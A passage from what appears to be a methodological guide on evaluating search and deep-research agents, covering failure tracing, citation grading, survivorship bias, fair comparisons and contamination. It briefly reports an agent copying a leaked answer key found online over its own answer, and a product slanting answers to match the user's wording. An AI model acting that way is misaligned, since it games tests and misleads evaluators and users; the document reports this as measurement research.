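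They also checked whether the difference between two CESS estimates could stand in for the experiment. Its rank correlation with the measured selection effect was only 0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other. Noise in the measured effect doesn't fully explain these low values, because a perfect stand-in would still reach about √0.68 = 0.82. When both searches replayed the same queries, the correlations fell to −0.03 and 0.09. These differences are therefore a poor way to find the questions where document choice did the most harm.

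### Trace each document through the log

Evaluators can rarely make a commercial product choose documents at random, but they can often get at least part of its log. They first pick the documents that should have affected the answer, using the pool and not the agent's report. For each one, they ask four questions in order and stop at the first "no":

| Question | How to check | If the answer is no |
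|---|---|---|
| Was it available? | Search for its exact title with the agent's own tool | The index or a paywall kept it out |
| Did it surface? | Look through the saved result lists, down to the last rank displayed | The queries, the ranking or early stopping lost it |
| Did the agent open it? | Look through the list of opened pages | The agent passed over it |
| Did the agent use it? | Compare the answer with what the page supports | The agent misread it or gave it too little weight |

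Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted failed runs in nearly this way in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* and checked five by hand. The correct answer to one question was Taj-ul-Masajid. The search results listed three of the four pages with the necessary evidence, but the agent instead opened parts of a page listing the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". In another run, the agent opened a page that contained the right answer, "red", but answered "white". A better search could not have helped in either run, because the search had already found the evidence.

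A list of lost documents isn't enough to explain a skew, because every search loses most of the documents. The evidence becomes one-sided only if the search loses more from one side, so the evaluator has to trace supporting documents as well as opposing ones. Suppose the meal-kit agent runs 20 times on the pool of ten supporting and ten opposing documents:

| Stage | Supporting | Opposing | Supporting per opposing |
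|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Surfaced | 160 | 64 | 2.5 |
| Opened | 80 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Cited | 72 | 15 | 4.8 |

The search multiplies the ratio by 2.5, the choice of pages multiplies it by 1.6, and the choice of citations multiplies it by 1.2. Most of the skew therefore appears before the agent opens anything. The agent also opened a smaller share of the opposing documents it could see (31% against 50%). An evaluator who counted only lost opposing documents would have missed this and attributed the whole problem to the 136 that the search never returned.

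A trace shows where a document dropped out, but an earlier decision may have caused the loss. For example, an insolvency report may be missing from the fourth round of results because of a success story the agent opened in the first round. To test this, the evaluator can restart the run from just before that choice, give the agent a different page and see whether the report appears. A trace can't show which documents the agent missed by stopping early, so the evaluator should also let some finished runs continue for a few more rounds. If the extra rounds return mostly opposing documents, stopping early contributed to the skew.

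### Why studies disagree about where searches fail

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, studied 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight agents on five sets of hard search questions. One annotator per run marked the earliest decisive error and gave it one of six causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Agent compared or updated its candidate answers badly | 27.2% |
| Agent did not look for or inspect key evidence | 22.8% |
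| Agent accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Agent trusted a source without checking it | 16.5% |
| Agent attached a fact to the wrong person or thing | 11.3% |
| Agent gave an answer without support | 3.0% |

In 25.0% of all failures, the right answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved. Liang and colleagues conclude that using evidence is a bigger problem than finding it.

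In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report almost the opposite. They gave ten models 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the US and Australia, each based on one official page. For every wrong answer, they turned search off, put the official page in the prompt and asked again. If the model was still wrong, they counted it as a comprehension failure. If it was now right, they checked the original log to see whether the model had searched and whether the search had returned the page. On average, the model had not searched in 34.5% of failures and had searched without finding the page in another 37.6%, for a total of 72.1%. Comprehension accounted for less than 5% of failures in every model.

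The questions explain part of the gap. A CIVI question has its whole answer on one page, so a model that has the page usually needs only to read it carefully. SearchAuditor questions often have several conditions, and the agent must check candidates against each one, so it can fail in more ways after finding the evidence. Wang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that questions matter, because they used the same agents and definitions on three collections. On a version of BrowseComp-Plus, no page with the necessary evidence surfaced for 43–47% of all questions, which is about two thirds of the failures. On two sets of Wikipedia questions, the largest group was questions the agent failed after opening such a page, at 48–60% of all questions.

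That last figure may be too high. Wang and colleagues counted a failure as one of use if the agent opened at least one necessary page, even if it never found a second page the question required. They also required an exact match with the expected answer, so a correct answer in different words could count as a failure.

The agents also differed in how much they searched. CIVI allowed three rounds of searching and ten pages, and let models answer without searching. Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 13.5% of questions, and 92.9% of its failures came from not searching or not finding the page. DeepSeek V3.2 searched on nearly every question, and 48.9% of its failures had those causes. In SearchAuditor, failed runs averaged 37 tool calls. Among its eight agents, those that made more calls tended to have a smaller share of failures from missing evidence (a correlation of −0.88). The share was around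 30% for the agents that searched least and 16–19% for those that searched most. This doesn't show that more searching caused the difference, because there were only eight agents and they also differed in other ways.

Definitions of failure matter at least as much. CIVI counts a retrieval failure whenever the search missed one particular page, even if it returned another page with the same information. SearchAuditor has a separate category for agents that trusted a source without checking it, which includes relying on a search excerpt without opening the original. The trace above would record many of those cases as documents the agent didn't open. Finding the answer's words in the retrieved text doesn't prove that the agent had the evidence, because those words also appeared in 12.4% of the failures that the annotators blamed on missing evidence.

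The share of errors attributed to failing to find the right page depends heavily on how that failure is defined. In a test on news questions by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, summarised in *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, retrieval failures caused 38.8% of errors. In another 32.7%, the model found an article on the right topic, but its details differed from those in the article behind the question. Counting both as failures to find the right page gives 71.5%, which is very close to CIVI's figure and nearly double the share from retrieval failures alone.

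SearchAuditor also excluded some search failures. Its annotators discarded 431 of 1,674 failed runs, for reasons that included search tools returning nothing and pages not loading. Even if all 431 had failed for lack of evidence, the share would have risen only to (284 + 431) / 1,674 = 43%, so the discarded runs can't explain the whole difference from CIVI.

CIVI's method may inflate its figure. Giving the model the right page removes every misleading page, and some answers may have improved because those pages were gone. A model that skipped the search might still have missed the right page if it had searched. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on at least 99% of questions and had the lowest accuracy of the ten models, 45%.

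Only one person labelled each run in SearchAuditor, starting from suggestions by Claude Opus 4.6, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree on the cause. Automatic labels are less reliable. The best automated method, running on GPT-5.5, chose the same cause as the annotator in 55% of runs, and matched both the cause and the approximate step in 38%. An evaluator can use a model to find suspicious steps in a long log, but should check the model's proposed cause against the log.

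So none of these percentages is a good prior for a new case. The evaluator of the meal-kit agent should trace the agent on questions of that kind and publish the rule for counting a document as found.

### Match the remedy to the cause

Knowing where the evidence was lost rules out some remedies. For example, a rule that makes the agent open more of its results can't recover a page that never surfaced. The evidence for each match varies a good deal:

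| Where the evidence is lost | Possible remedy | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did not search | Require a search for this kind of question | No. Liu and colleagues only suggest it |
| Page not available | Add a register, an archive or another engine | No |
| Page did not surface | Tell the agent to search for counter-evidence | Yes, by Xiao and Yu in fictional worlds, where it clearly helped three of six models |
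| Agent stopped too early | Require more rounds | Partly. Error fell with more rounds, but the order of results still mattered |
| Page surfaced, agent did not open it | Show headings and a relevant excerpt for each result | Yes, for accuracy |
| Agent opened the page but did not use it | Check the answer against the evidence before finishing | No. Liu and colleagues only suggest it |

Wang and colleagues tested excerpts using a system that shows each result with its section headings and a 25-word excerpt chosen to fit the query. Removing only the excerpt lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points on the three collections. The full system also had fewer cases than an ordinary search agent in which a necessary page appeared in the results but the agent didn't open it, though the system changed several things besides the excerpt.

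The same system lets the agent filter pages by exact conditions, such as a word in the title or a range of dates. This raised accuracy in all nine comparisons with a version that had no filter. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose even though the filter didn't surface more of the necessary pages. With the default ranking, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 37.2% while the measure of necessary pages surfaced fell from 62.9% to 56.6%. For a question like the investor's, a filter could easily make the evidence more one-sided, for example if the agent requires "meal kit" in the title and the insolvency notices contain only company names.

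Liang and colleagues tested a repair system that finds the probable error in a failed run, restarts the agent from that point and tells it what to do differently. This corrected 17.4% of the failed runs by Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, compared with 9.4% for simply starting again. A general hint to reconsider, given at the same point, corrected only 5.6%, so the specific advice mattered. But they don't break the results down by cause, and they applied the repairs only to runs they already knew had failed. An evaluator who doesn't know which answers are wrong might also apply repairs to runs that were already correct.

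Apart from the test by Xiao and Yu, these studies measured whether agents answered more questions correctly, not whether they read a more representative sample. An evaluator can test the sample by changing one part of the search and repeating the trace. Suppose that, in the table of 20 runs, new queries return equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents, and the agent still opens 50% of the supporting ones and 31% of the opposing ones. The average for opened documents should then fall from +0.60 to about +0.23. If it falls much further, the more balanced results have probably also changed which pages the agent chooses. If it hardly changes, the agent is probably offsetting the more balanced results by skipping more of the opposing pages.

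## Grade a cited report against evidence the agent did not choose

Many evaluators have no log, only a finished report with links. The obvious way to grade it is to open each link and compare the page with the sentence that cites it. This catches invented sources and misread numbers but, as the meal-kit report showed, not missing documents. Xiao and colleagues point out that a report can also pass checks for factual correctness and usefulness even though the agent gathered one-sided evidence.

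### What a citation check measures

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) turns complaints from an earlier user study into eight measures. Its software splits an answer into statements, and a language model then decides whether each listed source supports each statement.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Answers to debate questions that lack statements for one side |
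| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers with the most confident tone on a five-point scale |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources in the smallest set that would support the same statements |
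| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations, as a share of all those possible with the listed sources |

None of these measures uses a document from outside the report. Citation thoroughness is the easiest to misread, because an answer can score 100% on it while omitting every document the agent didn't list.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues entered 303 questions into the products' public websites. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a site that presents arguments on both sides of disputed issues, and got the other 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results date from August 2025, and the companies have since released newer models, so the table doesn't show which product is best today.

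| Product | One-sided answers | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| You.com ARI | 0.0% | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 31.4% | 58.9% |
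| You.com search | 51.6% | 68.3% | 30.8% |
| Bing search | 48.7% | 65.8% | 23.1% |
| Perplexity search | 83.4% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 90.4% | 39.8% | 47.0% |

Citation accuracy is a poor measure of balance. GPT-5 deep research had the most accurate citations but gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. ARI, a research product from You.com, never gave a one-sided answer, but its citations were accurate only half as often as GPT-5's. A cautious tone doesn't reliably indicate balance either. Copilot Think Deeper gave no overconfident answers, but 95% of its answers were one-sided.

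The figures for unsupported statements are less certain. In 100 test cases, the model's judgments of whether a source supported a statement correlated only moderately with human judgments (0.62). The software also couldn't read roughly 15% of the linked pages, so it may have counted some statements as unsupported because their source was behind a paywall.

The test for one-sidedness is easy to pass, because a single opposing statement is enough. The meal-kit report would pass with its one opposing source. A report could also fail simply because one side had no credible evidence. Some of the questions invite a one-sided answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 deep research answered one-sidedly whichever way the question leaned, which suggests that it was following the user's wording.

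### An accurate citation for a doubtful claim

A page can support a sentence and still be out of date, disputed or unrepresentative. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a sentence as supported only if sources back every part of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part.

An older test set includes the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study paired with the claim supports it, since current users had 0.83 times the risk of non-users. Later studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, but they covered broader outcomes, such as high blood pressure, so it is debatable whether they contradict the claim. A citation check would pass the claim, but someone who knew the later studies would at least want to qualify it.

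Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of 944 claims from 20 deep research reports. The test portion contains 621 claims from 15 of the reports. PhD students wrote questions in their own fields and judged reports on those questions. Excluding errors the researchers had planted, 27.0% of the test claims failed.

Xiao and colleagues cite this work as documenting reports with claims that are supported by their cited sources but conflict with wider evidence. The ADHD claim is an example, but the 27.0% failure rate doesn't measure how common such conflicts are, because it also counts invented sources, misread numbers and other errors that a citation check could catch. The rate also comes from a sample that deliberately included more of the claims an automatic checker had doubted, so the rate for all claims in these reports is probably lower.

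The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others and planted errors in 120 of them. Working alone, the experts judged only 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%), whereas someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

### Judges that search for themselves

An automated judge can look for evidence beyond the report's own links. SAFE, an early example that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, breaks an answer into small factual claims, sends a series of Google queries about each one, and decides from the search excerpts whether they support the claim. A later system, FIRE, decides after each search whether to give a verdict or write another query. Newer judges are research agents themselves and can read whole documents.

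Huang and colleagues compared these approaches on their 621 test claims, using GPT-4.1 in each. SAFE, FIRE and two similar systems judged between 52.5% and 58.5% of the claims correctly. About 59% of the claims were supported, so none of the four did better than a judge that accepted every claim. The four systems worked mainly from short excerpts, which rarely covered the whole of a complex claim, and they often judged a claim unsupported when a search failed. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims.

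GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, made the opposite mistake. It accepted 99% of the supported claims, but a third of all the claims it accepted were unsupported. Its overall accuracy was 69.1%, and a larger search budget didn't improve it.

Huang and colleagues' own judge, DeepFact-Eval, reached 83.4% accuracy. It reads the whole report for context, searches Google in up to two rounds of five queries, summarises the results, and then checks the documents for details the summaries left out. This costs about $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

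This comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval, because the experts revised the benchmark's answers in three rounds, and in two of those rounds they reviewed DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. On two older test sets, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the existing answers 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. After re-examining the disagreements, the researchers estimated its accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%. They didn't re-examine the agreements, so the correction could only raise its score.

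### How a judge repeats the agent's omissions

DeepFact-Eval starts from a claim in the report, as the older systems do. If a meal-kit report describes four thriving companies, the judge searches for those four and confirms that they are thriving. Nothing in the report prompts it to search for companies the report never mentions. The omitted companies that closed don't contradict any sentence about the thriving ones. They matter only to the report's conclusion, and a judge that tests the conclusion in the report's own words may also miss them. In the fictional worlds described earlier, queries that contained a wrong answer mostly returned documents supporting it.

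A judge can also rely on a source it took from the report. A sentence in one of the benchmark's reports described research on training special models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the sentence because the cited paper described another team's work that way. The human expert rejected it because that team had used existing language models rather than training a new one.

A judge that uses the same search engine as the agent can also repeat the agent's omissions. SAFE and DeepFact-Eval both use Google. If the agent also used Google, neither search will find a page that Google doesn't index, and the judge's agreement with the report will look like independent confirmation.

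Even a modest separate search can reveal that an agent missed much of the evidence. Suppose the meal-kit agent missed nine of the ten opposing documents, and a separate search has a 40% chance of finding each of those nine. If those chances are independent, the search has about a 1% chance (0.6⁹) of finding none of them. A judge that repeats the agent's queries on the same engine could miss all nine every time.

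A better model does not make up for missing evidence. When Huang and colleagues had one agent review another's verdicts, it made little difference whether the reviewer was the stronger or the weaker agent. They conclude that the reviewer was limited by the evidence available to it, not by its skill in weighing that evidence.

### When retrieval turns right verdicts wrong

Judging whether a research idea is new is a hard test for a judge that searches, because the answer depends partly on what the search fails to find. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested this with 308 ideas. Half came from accepted papers at a machine-learning conference whose reviewers had praised their originality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the other half in a single attempt without access to the literature, and the researchers assumed that these ideas were not novel. (A professor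 who compared 30 pairs, mostly ones that a strong judge had got wrong, agreed with this assumption every time.)

Each judge assessed the ideas with and without the abstracts of five earlier papers. To find these papers, a model wrote queries based on the idea's main contributions, much as the claim checkers base their queries on the report.

With the abstracts, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong verdict on 22 ideas that it had judged correctly without them. Sternlicht and colleagues don't count the verdicts that the abstracts corrected, but their published scores imply that there were 25:

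| GPT-5.4's verdicts | Without abstracts | With abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Novel ideas judged correctly | 70 of 154 | 81 of 154 |
| Generated ideas judged correctly | 154 of 154 | 146 of 154 |
| Total correct | 224 | 227 |

So 47 verdicts changed, for a net gain of three. An evaluator who compared only the totals would conclude that retrieval made almost no difference.

Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten of the 22 new errors. In some, the judge matched each part of an idea to a different earlier paper and then judged the combination not to be new. One such idea combined two known ways of measuring the difference between probability distributions. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 identified the parts as familiar but described the result as "a genuinely new synthesis". With the abstracts, it described the same idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In other cases, the judge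 dismissed the whole idea because of one similar paper.

The abstracts could also make an ordinary idea look new. GPT-5.4 had dismissed a generated proposal for modelling taste and smell as a broad combination of known parts. After reading five abstracts, none of which covered the whole proposal, it called the proposal novel, treating those five papers as if they were the whole literature. The instructions may have encouraged this by defining novelty relative to the papers supplied. A judge of a research report could make the same mistake if it accepted "no study has found harm" after a search that returned five studies.

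When both halves of the test set came from human authors, retrieval did raise GPT-5.4's combined score for novel and non-novel ideas, from 66.6 to 72.6 out of 100. Unlimited searching isn't clearly better than five abstracts, though. On the set with generated ideas, a judge based on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with no cap on its searches, scored 78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts. Because the judges used different models, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the extra searching.

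The wording of the instructions had a larger effect than retrieval. In a version of the test that showed two ideas at a time, GPT-5.4 picked the novel one in 93.5% of pairs when told that conference reviewers had judged only one of the two novel, and in 40.9% of the same pairs when not told this.

### A procedure for grading

These results suggest keeping the judge's search separate from the report for as long as possible:

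1. Before reading the report, write queries from the original question and save the documents they return, following the earlier rules for building a pool.
2. Run the queries on a search engine that the agent did not use. Add a source outside general web search, such as an insolvency register for the meal-kit question.
3. Score the direction of each document without knowing whether the report cites it.
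4. Read the report and calculate its citation support, the share of citations whose page supports the sentence.
5. Calculate its coverage, the share of the documents on each side whose findings appear in the report.
6. Search for evidence against the report's main conclusion.
7. Repeat any automated verdicts with differently worded instructions, and have a person settle the ones that change.

The evidence from the sixth step is one-sided by design, so it belongs in a separate list, not in the pool. It can still reveal a serious omission, such as an official count of closures that contradicts the report's conclusion.

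Citation support and coverage should also be scored separately. Suppose two agents report on the pool of ten supporting and ten opposing meal-kit documents. Report A has five citations, all accurate, while Report B has seven, one of which links to an irrelevant page.

| Measure | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Citation support | 5/5 = 100% | 6/7 = 86% |
| Supporting documents covered | 4/10 = 40% | 3/10 = 30% |
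| Opposing documents covered | 1/10 = 10% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Average of citation support and overall coverage | 62.5% | 58% |

Report A has the higher combined average, although its evidence is far more one-sided. Report B has one bad link, which an editor could fix in a minute. Report A's gap between 40% and 10% could still be due to chance unless it persists across repeated runs.

A short report can't discuss every document, so low coverage is not a fault in itself. The gap in coverage between the two sides is more informative. Counting documents can also understate the coverage of a report that cites one good summary. If a single page from the insolvency register lists all six closed companies, a report that uses it has covered six cases, so for questions like this the evaluator should count companies instead.

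### How much evidence supports each step

The experiments support only part of this procedure. Huang and colleagues show that a judge can assess claims better by searching and reading full documents than by relying on excerpts, but they didn't measure whether it also detects omissions. Their judge and the one in the novelty study both based their queries on the text they were assessing, so neither result shows how much an evaluator gains by starting from the original question.

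The evidence for using a second search engine is indirect. The earlier audits found that different search systems often return different pages, but they didn't test whether adding a second system improves grading. Xiao and Yu's experiment on searching for counter-evidence had mixed results, which may not apply to judges because it tested agents that were answering questions. The case for separate scores is stronger, since the DeepTRACE results show that accurate citations and one-sided answers often occur together.

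Direct evidence supports having a person settle disputes. Huang and colleagues' experts first judged the 143 hidden claims alone, with 60.8% accuracy. Their accuracy rose to about 80% after they reviewed an agent's verdicts and evidence, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. In the first review, the experts corrected 32 of their 40 errors where the agent was right, and kept their own correct answer in 19 of the 23 cases where the agent was wrong. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had judged wrongly.

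## Compare agents on the same cases and the same access to evidence

Even a good grading procedure can rank two agents wrongly if one of them had easier questions or a better search engine. Suppose two equally good agents each correctly work out what happened to 80% of surviving meal-kit companies and 40% of closed ones. One agent is tested on 90 survivors and 10 closed companies and scores (72 + 4) / 100 = 76%. The other is tested on 40 survivors and 60 closed companies and scores (32 + 24) / 100 = 56%, a 20-point gap caused entirely by the choice of companies.

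### When retrieval only seems to help

An evaluator can make the same mistake when comparing an agent with itself. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, describe a case from outside web search. Their agent repairs faults in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. Before acting on a fault, it retrieves its own records of similar past incidents. In an analysis of a month of ordinary operation, the agent did 19% better when it had retrieved relevant records than when it had not.

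A relevant record exists only if the agent has dealt with a similar incident before. The comparison was therefore between familiar incidents and new ones, and the new ones would probably have been harder with or without retrieval.

To test the effect of retrieval, Odmark and his co-authors deliberately caused the same three faults many times, with retrieval on in half the runs and off in the other half. Retrieval turns each incident into a list of numbers and looks for past incidents with similar numbers. In the runs with retrieval off, the software used meaningless numbers, so no past incident was similar enough to pass the cut-off and the agent saw no records. The agent, the faults and the scoring were the same in both halves.

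The average score was 0.801 across 60 runs with retrieval and 0.762 across 60 runs without it. The 3.9-point difference was not statistically significant, with a rough 95% range of −2 to +10 points. Retrieval clearly helped with only one of the three faults, a missing entry in the stored credentials, where it added 5.8 points.

Odmark and colleagues say the 19% collapsed to 3.9 points once they had a proper control. I think this is an overstatement, because the 19% came from real incidents and the 3.9 points from three artificial faults, and retrieval might help more with one kind than the other. Switching retrieval off at random during real incidents would have measured the bias directly. Still, the 19% is poor evidence that retrieval helps, whatever the true effect is.

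An evaluation of a search agent needs the same control. If an evaluator compares the agent's accuracy on companies where it found an insolvency record with its accuracy on the rest, the result depends partly on which companies are well documented. The evaluator can avoid this by running every question both with search on and with search off.

### Questions written after the outcome

People who write tests for agents can overlook failed companies, just as agents can. Many forecasting tests ask about events that have already happened, and some use questions generated from news reports published afterwards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would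 have been zero. But newspapers write less about a company once it has closed, so a question generator working from 2025 news is unlikely to produce that question.

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, make the same argument about bankrupt and delisted firms. They point out that predicting distress is central to managing financial risk, so these tests leave out some of the cases that matter most. Neither paper measures how many such questions are missing, but Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2% discussed survivorship bias.

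Selection can also over-represent failures. Suppose a test built in 2026 includes questions about whether meal-kit companies launched in 2018 will still be trading in 2030. If the test keeps only questions that already have an answer, every answer is "no", because only a closure can settle such a question before 2030. An agent can use this selection rule to get full marks without any research. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had answers that could be inferred in this way.

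They recommend keeping only questions whose possible answers could all be checked by the time of the test. Kong and colleagues recommend starting from all companies that existed on the date of the question, including those that later disappeared. The old industry directory and the five-year limit used earlier for the meal-kit question satisfy both rules.

### Human baselines that have already been filtered

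A similar problem affects comparisons between models and people. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* reports that ideas from language models are much more likely than published papers to connect two existing lines of work. Dahl (2026) objects that the models' ideas are first attempts, while published papers have already been filtered by colleagues, funders and reviewers. Such ideas are easy to think of and easy to reject, so they could be common among people's first ideas but rare in print.

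Suppose people have 100 ideas, and 50 of them connect two fields. If 10% of the connecting ideas and 40% of the others get published, the published papers contain 5 connecting ideas and 20 others. Selection alone has reduced the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 20%.

Dahl doesn't estimate the real publication rates, so his comment shows only that filtering could explain the gap. He proposes giving human researchers the same background papers as the models and asking the researchers for their first ideas. Anyone who compares an agent's first draft with published analyst reports needs a similar check, because the analysts didn't publish their weaker drafts.

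### The same agent with a better search tool

A fair comparison of two agents requires the same search tools as well as the same questions. The *BrowseComp-Plus* test collection contains 830 hard questions and 100,195 saved web pages. Every agent searches the same pages, so Chen and colleagues could vary the search tool while keeping everything else the same. One tool ranked pages by matching words, and the other used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that compares the meaning of the query with that of each page.

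| Model | No search | Matching words | Comparing meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

Changing the search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and reduced its average number of searches from 23.2 to 21.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 4.4 points with word matching but lost to it by 6.7 points with the better tool. The ranking depended on the search tool, so neither order is the true one, and an evaluator who tested only one tool would not have known this.

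An agent's accuracy also depends on how much of each page it can read. In the main test, the agents saw only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each result. When GPT-4.1 could also open full pages, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. When it received all the supporting documents and didn't have to search, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly.

These results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The search tool still seems to matter, since adding a filter to it raised accuracy on a version of this collection in the 2026 *Search, Inspect, Fetch* experiments described earlier.

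Agents can also have unequal access to evidence because their models learned different facts in training, and a fixed collection can't remove that difference. In the no-search column, GPT-5 and o3 answered 20–26% of the questions from memory, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the models' training data may have included the benchmark. *LiveBrowseComp* reduces the problem by asking about very recent facts, and a run without search shows how large the problem is.

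### What a fixed collection leaves out

A saved collection of web pages gives every agent access to the same evidence, but it tests fewer skills than the live web. Pages don't change, no site blocks the agent, and the answer is always somewhere in the collection. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from dead links or realises that the web has no answer.

The way the documents were chosen could also favour some agents. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. Of the original 1,266 questions, they dropped 124 because o3 supplied no usable evidence and 137 because they could not download a page. Human annotators checked the remaining 1,005, searched for missing evidence, and kept 830.

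Thirty-four percent of the questions dropped out, many because the evidence was hard to find even for someone who knew the answer. The remaining set is probably easier to research than the original. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also suit agents that search as o3 does. Giving every agent in the table the same collection doesn't make that collection neutral between them.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) replace the web altogether in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*. They write questions about invented future events involving real companies, athletes and products. A language model acts as the search engine and writes news excerpts consistent with a fixed list of facts. Agents can't answer from memory, and the answers don't go out of date as answers to real questions do. Some real questions also become easy once somebody publishes a page that answers them directly.

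The simulated engine returns useful facts only for narrow queries about one thing at a time and is designed to return noise for broad ones. This tests whether an agent can break a question into parts, but it may penalise a broad query that would work well on Google. The simulation also has no bankrupt companies with vanished websites unless someone adds them. A saved part of the real web is more useful for measuring survivorship bias, but the live web is still needed to check that the result holds outside the saved part.

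### Answers that are already online

Live tests are vulnerable to search-time contamination, in which an agent retrieves pages containing the test's questions or answers during the test. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) distinguishes this from contamination through training data. An agent can find the answers during a test even if its model was never trained on them.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity agents on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one logged run, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one it had found, and adopted the one it had found.

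The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the total score was only about 0.03 × 15 = 0.5 points. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link in these tests, so comparing them with Perplexity's agents would have been slightly unfair. The count included only Hugging Face pages with the test's name in their address.

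Repeating the same questions with the site blocked revealed an effect that comparing different questions had missed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agents were no more accurate on questions with leaked answers than on the rest, which suggested that the leaks had not raised their scores. But blocking the site lowered the accuracy of Perplexity's deep research agent on its leaked questions. Those questions were probably harder than the rest, which would have hidden the benefit of the leak.

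Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the contents of retrieved pages, including pages outside Hugging Face. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites often copy, the agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 87.3% overall and 97.5% on questions where it retrieved a page with the answer but no page with only the question.

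The commercial agents differed far more. On 100 questions from MedQA, another exam set, Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 questions, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu, which seems to search mainly curated sources, for none. But on a test built from articles in the medical database PubMed, Valyu's rate was 78%. How much contamination an agent encounters depends on both the sources it searches and the source of the test.

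A high leakage rate may inflate a score only slightly. The MedQA questions were so easy for Gemini that it got 97 of the 100 right without search. It got 99 right with search, so the 60 leaked answers can have added only about two points.

### Date filters that let the future in

Tests on past forecasting questions are especially vulnerable because almost any recent page may reveal the outcome. Evaluators usually ask the search engine for pages published before a cut-off date. To check whether this works, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the filter set to the day each question opened. They then had a language model examine about 100 pages per question.

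| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the cut-off | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had an old publication date but newer text. A missile-test database dated 2017 had entries up to 2023, which answered a question that opened in 2021. Other pages showed an old article beside a newer list of related stories. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. Omissions could also be informative, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 mentioned no war.

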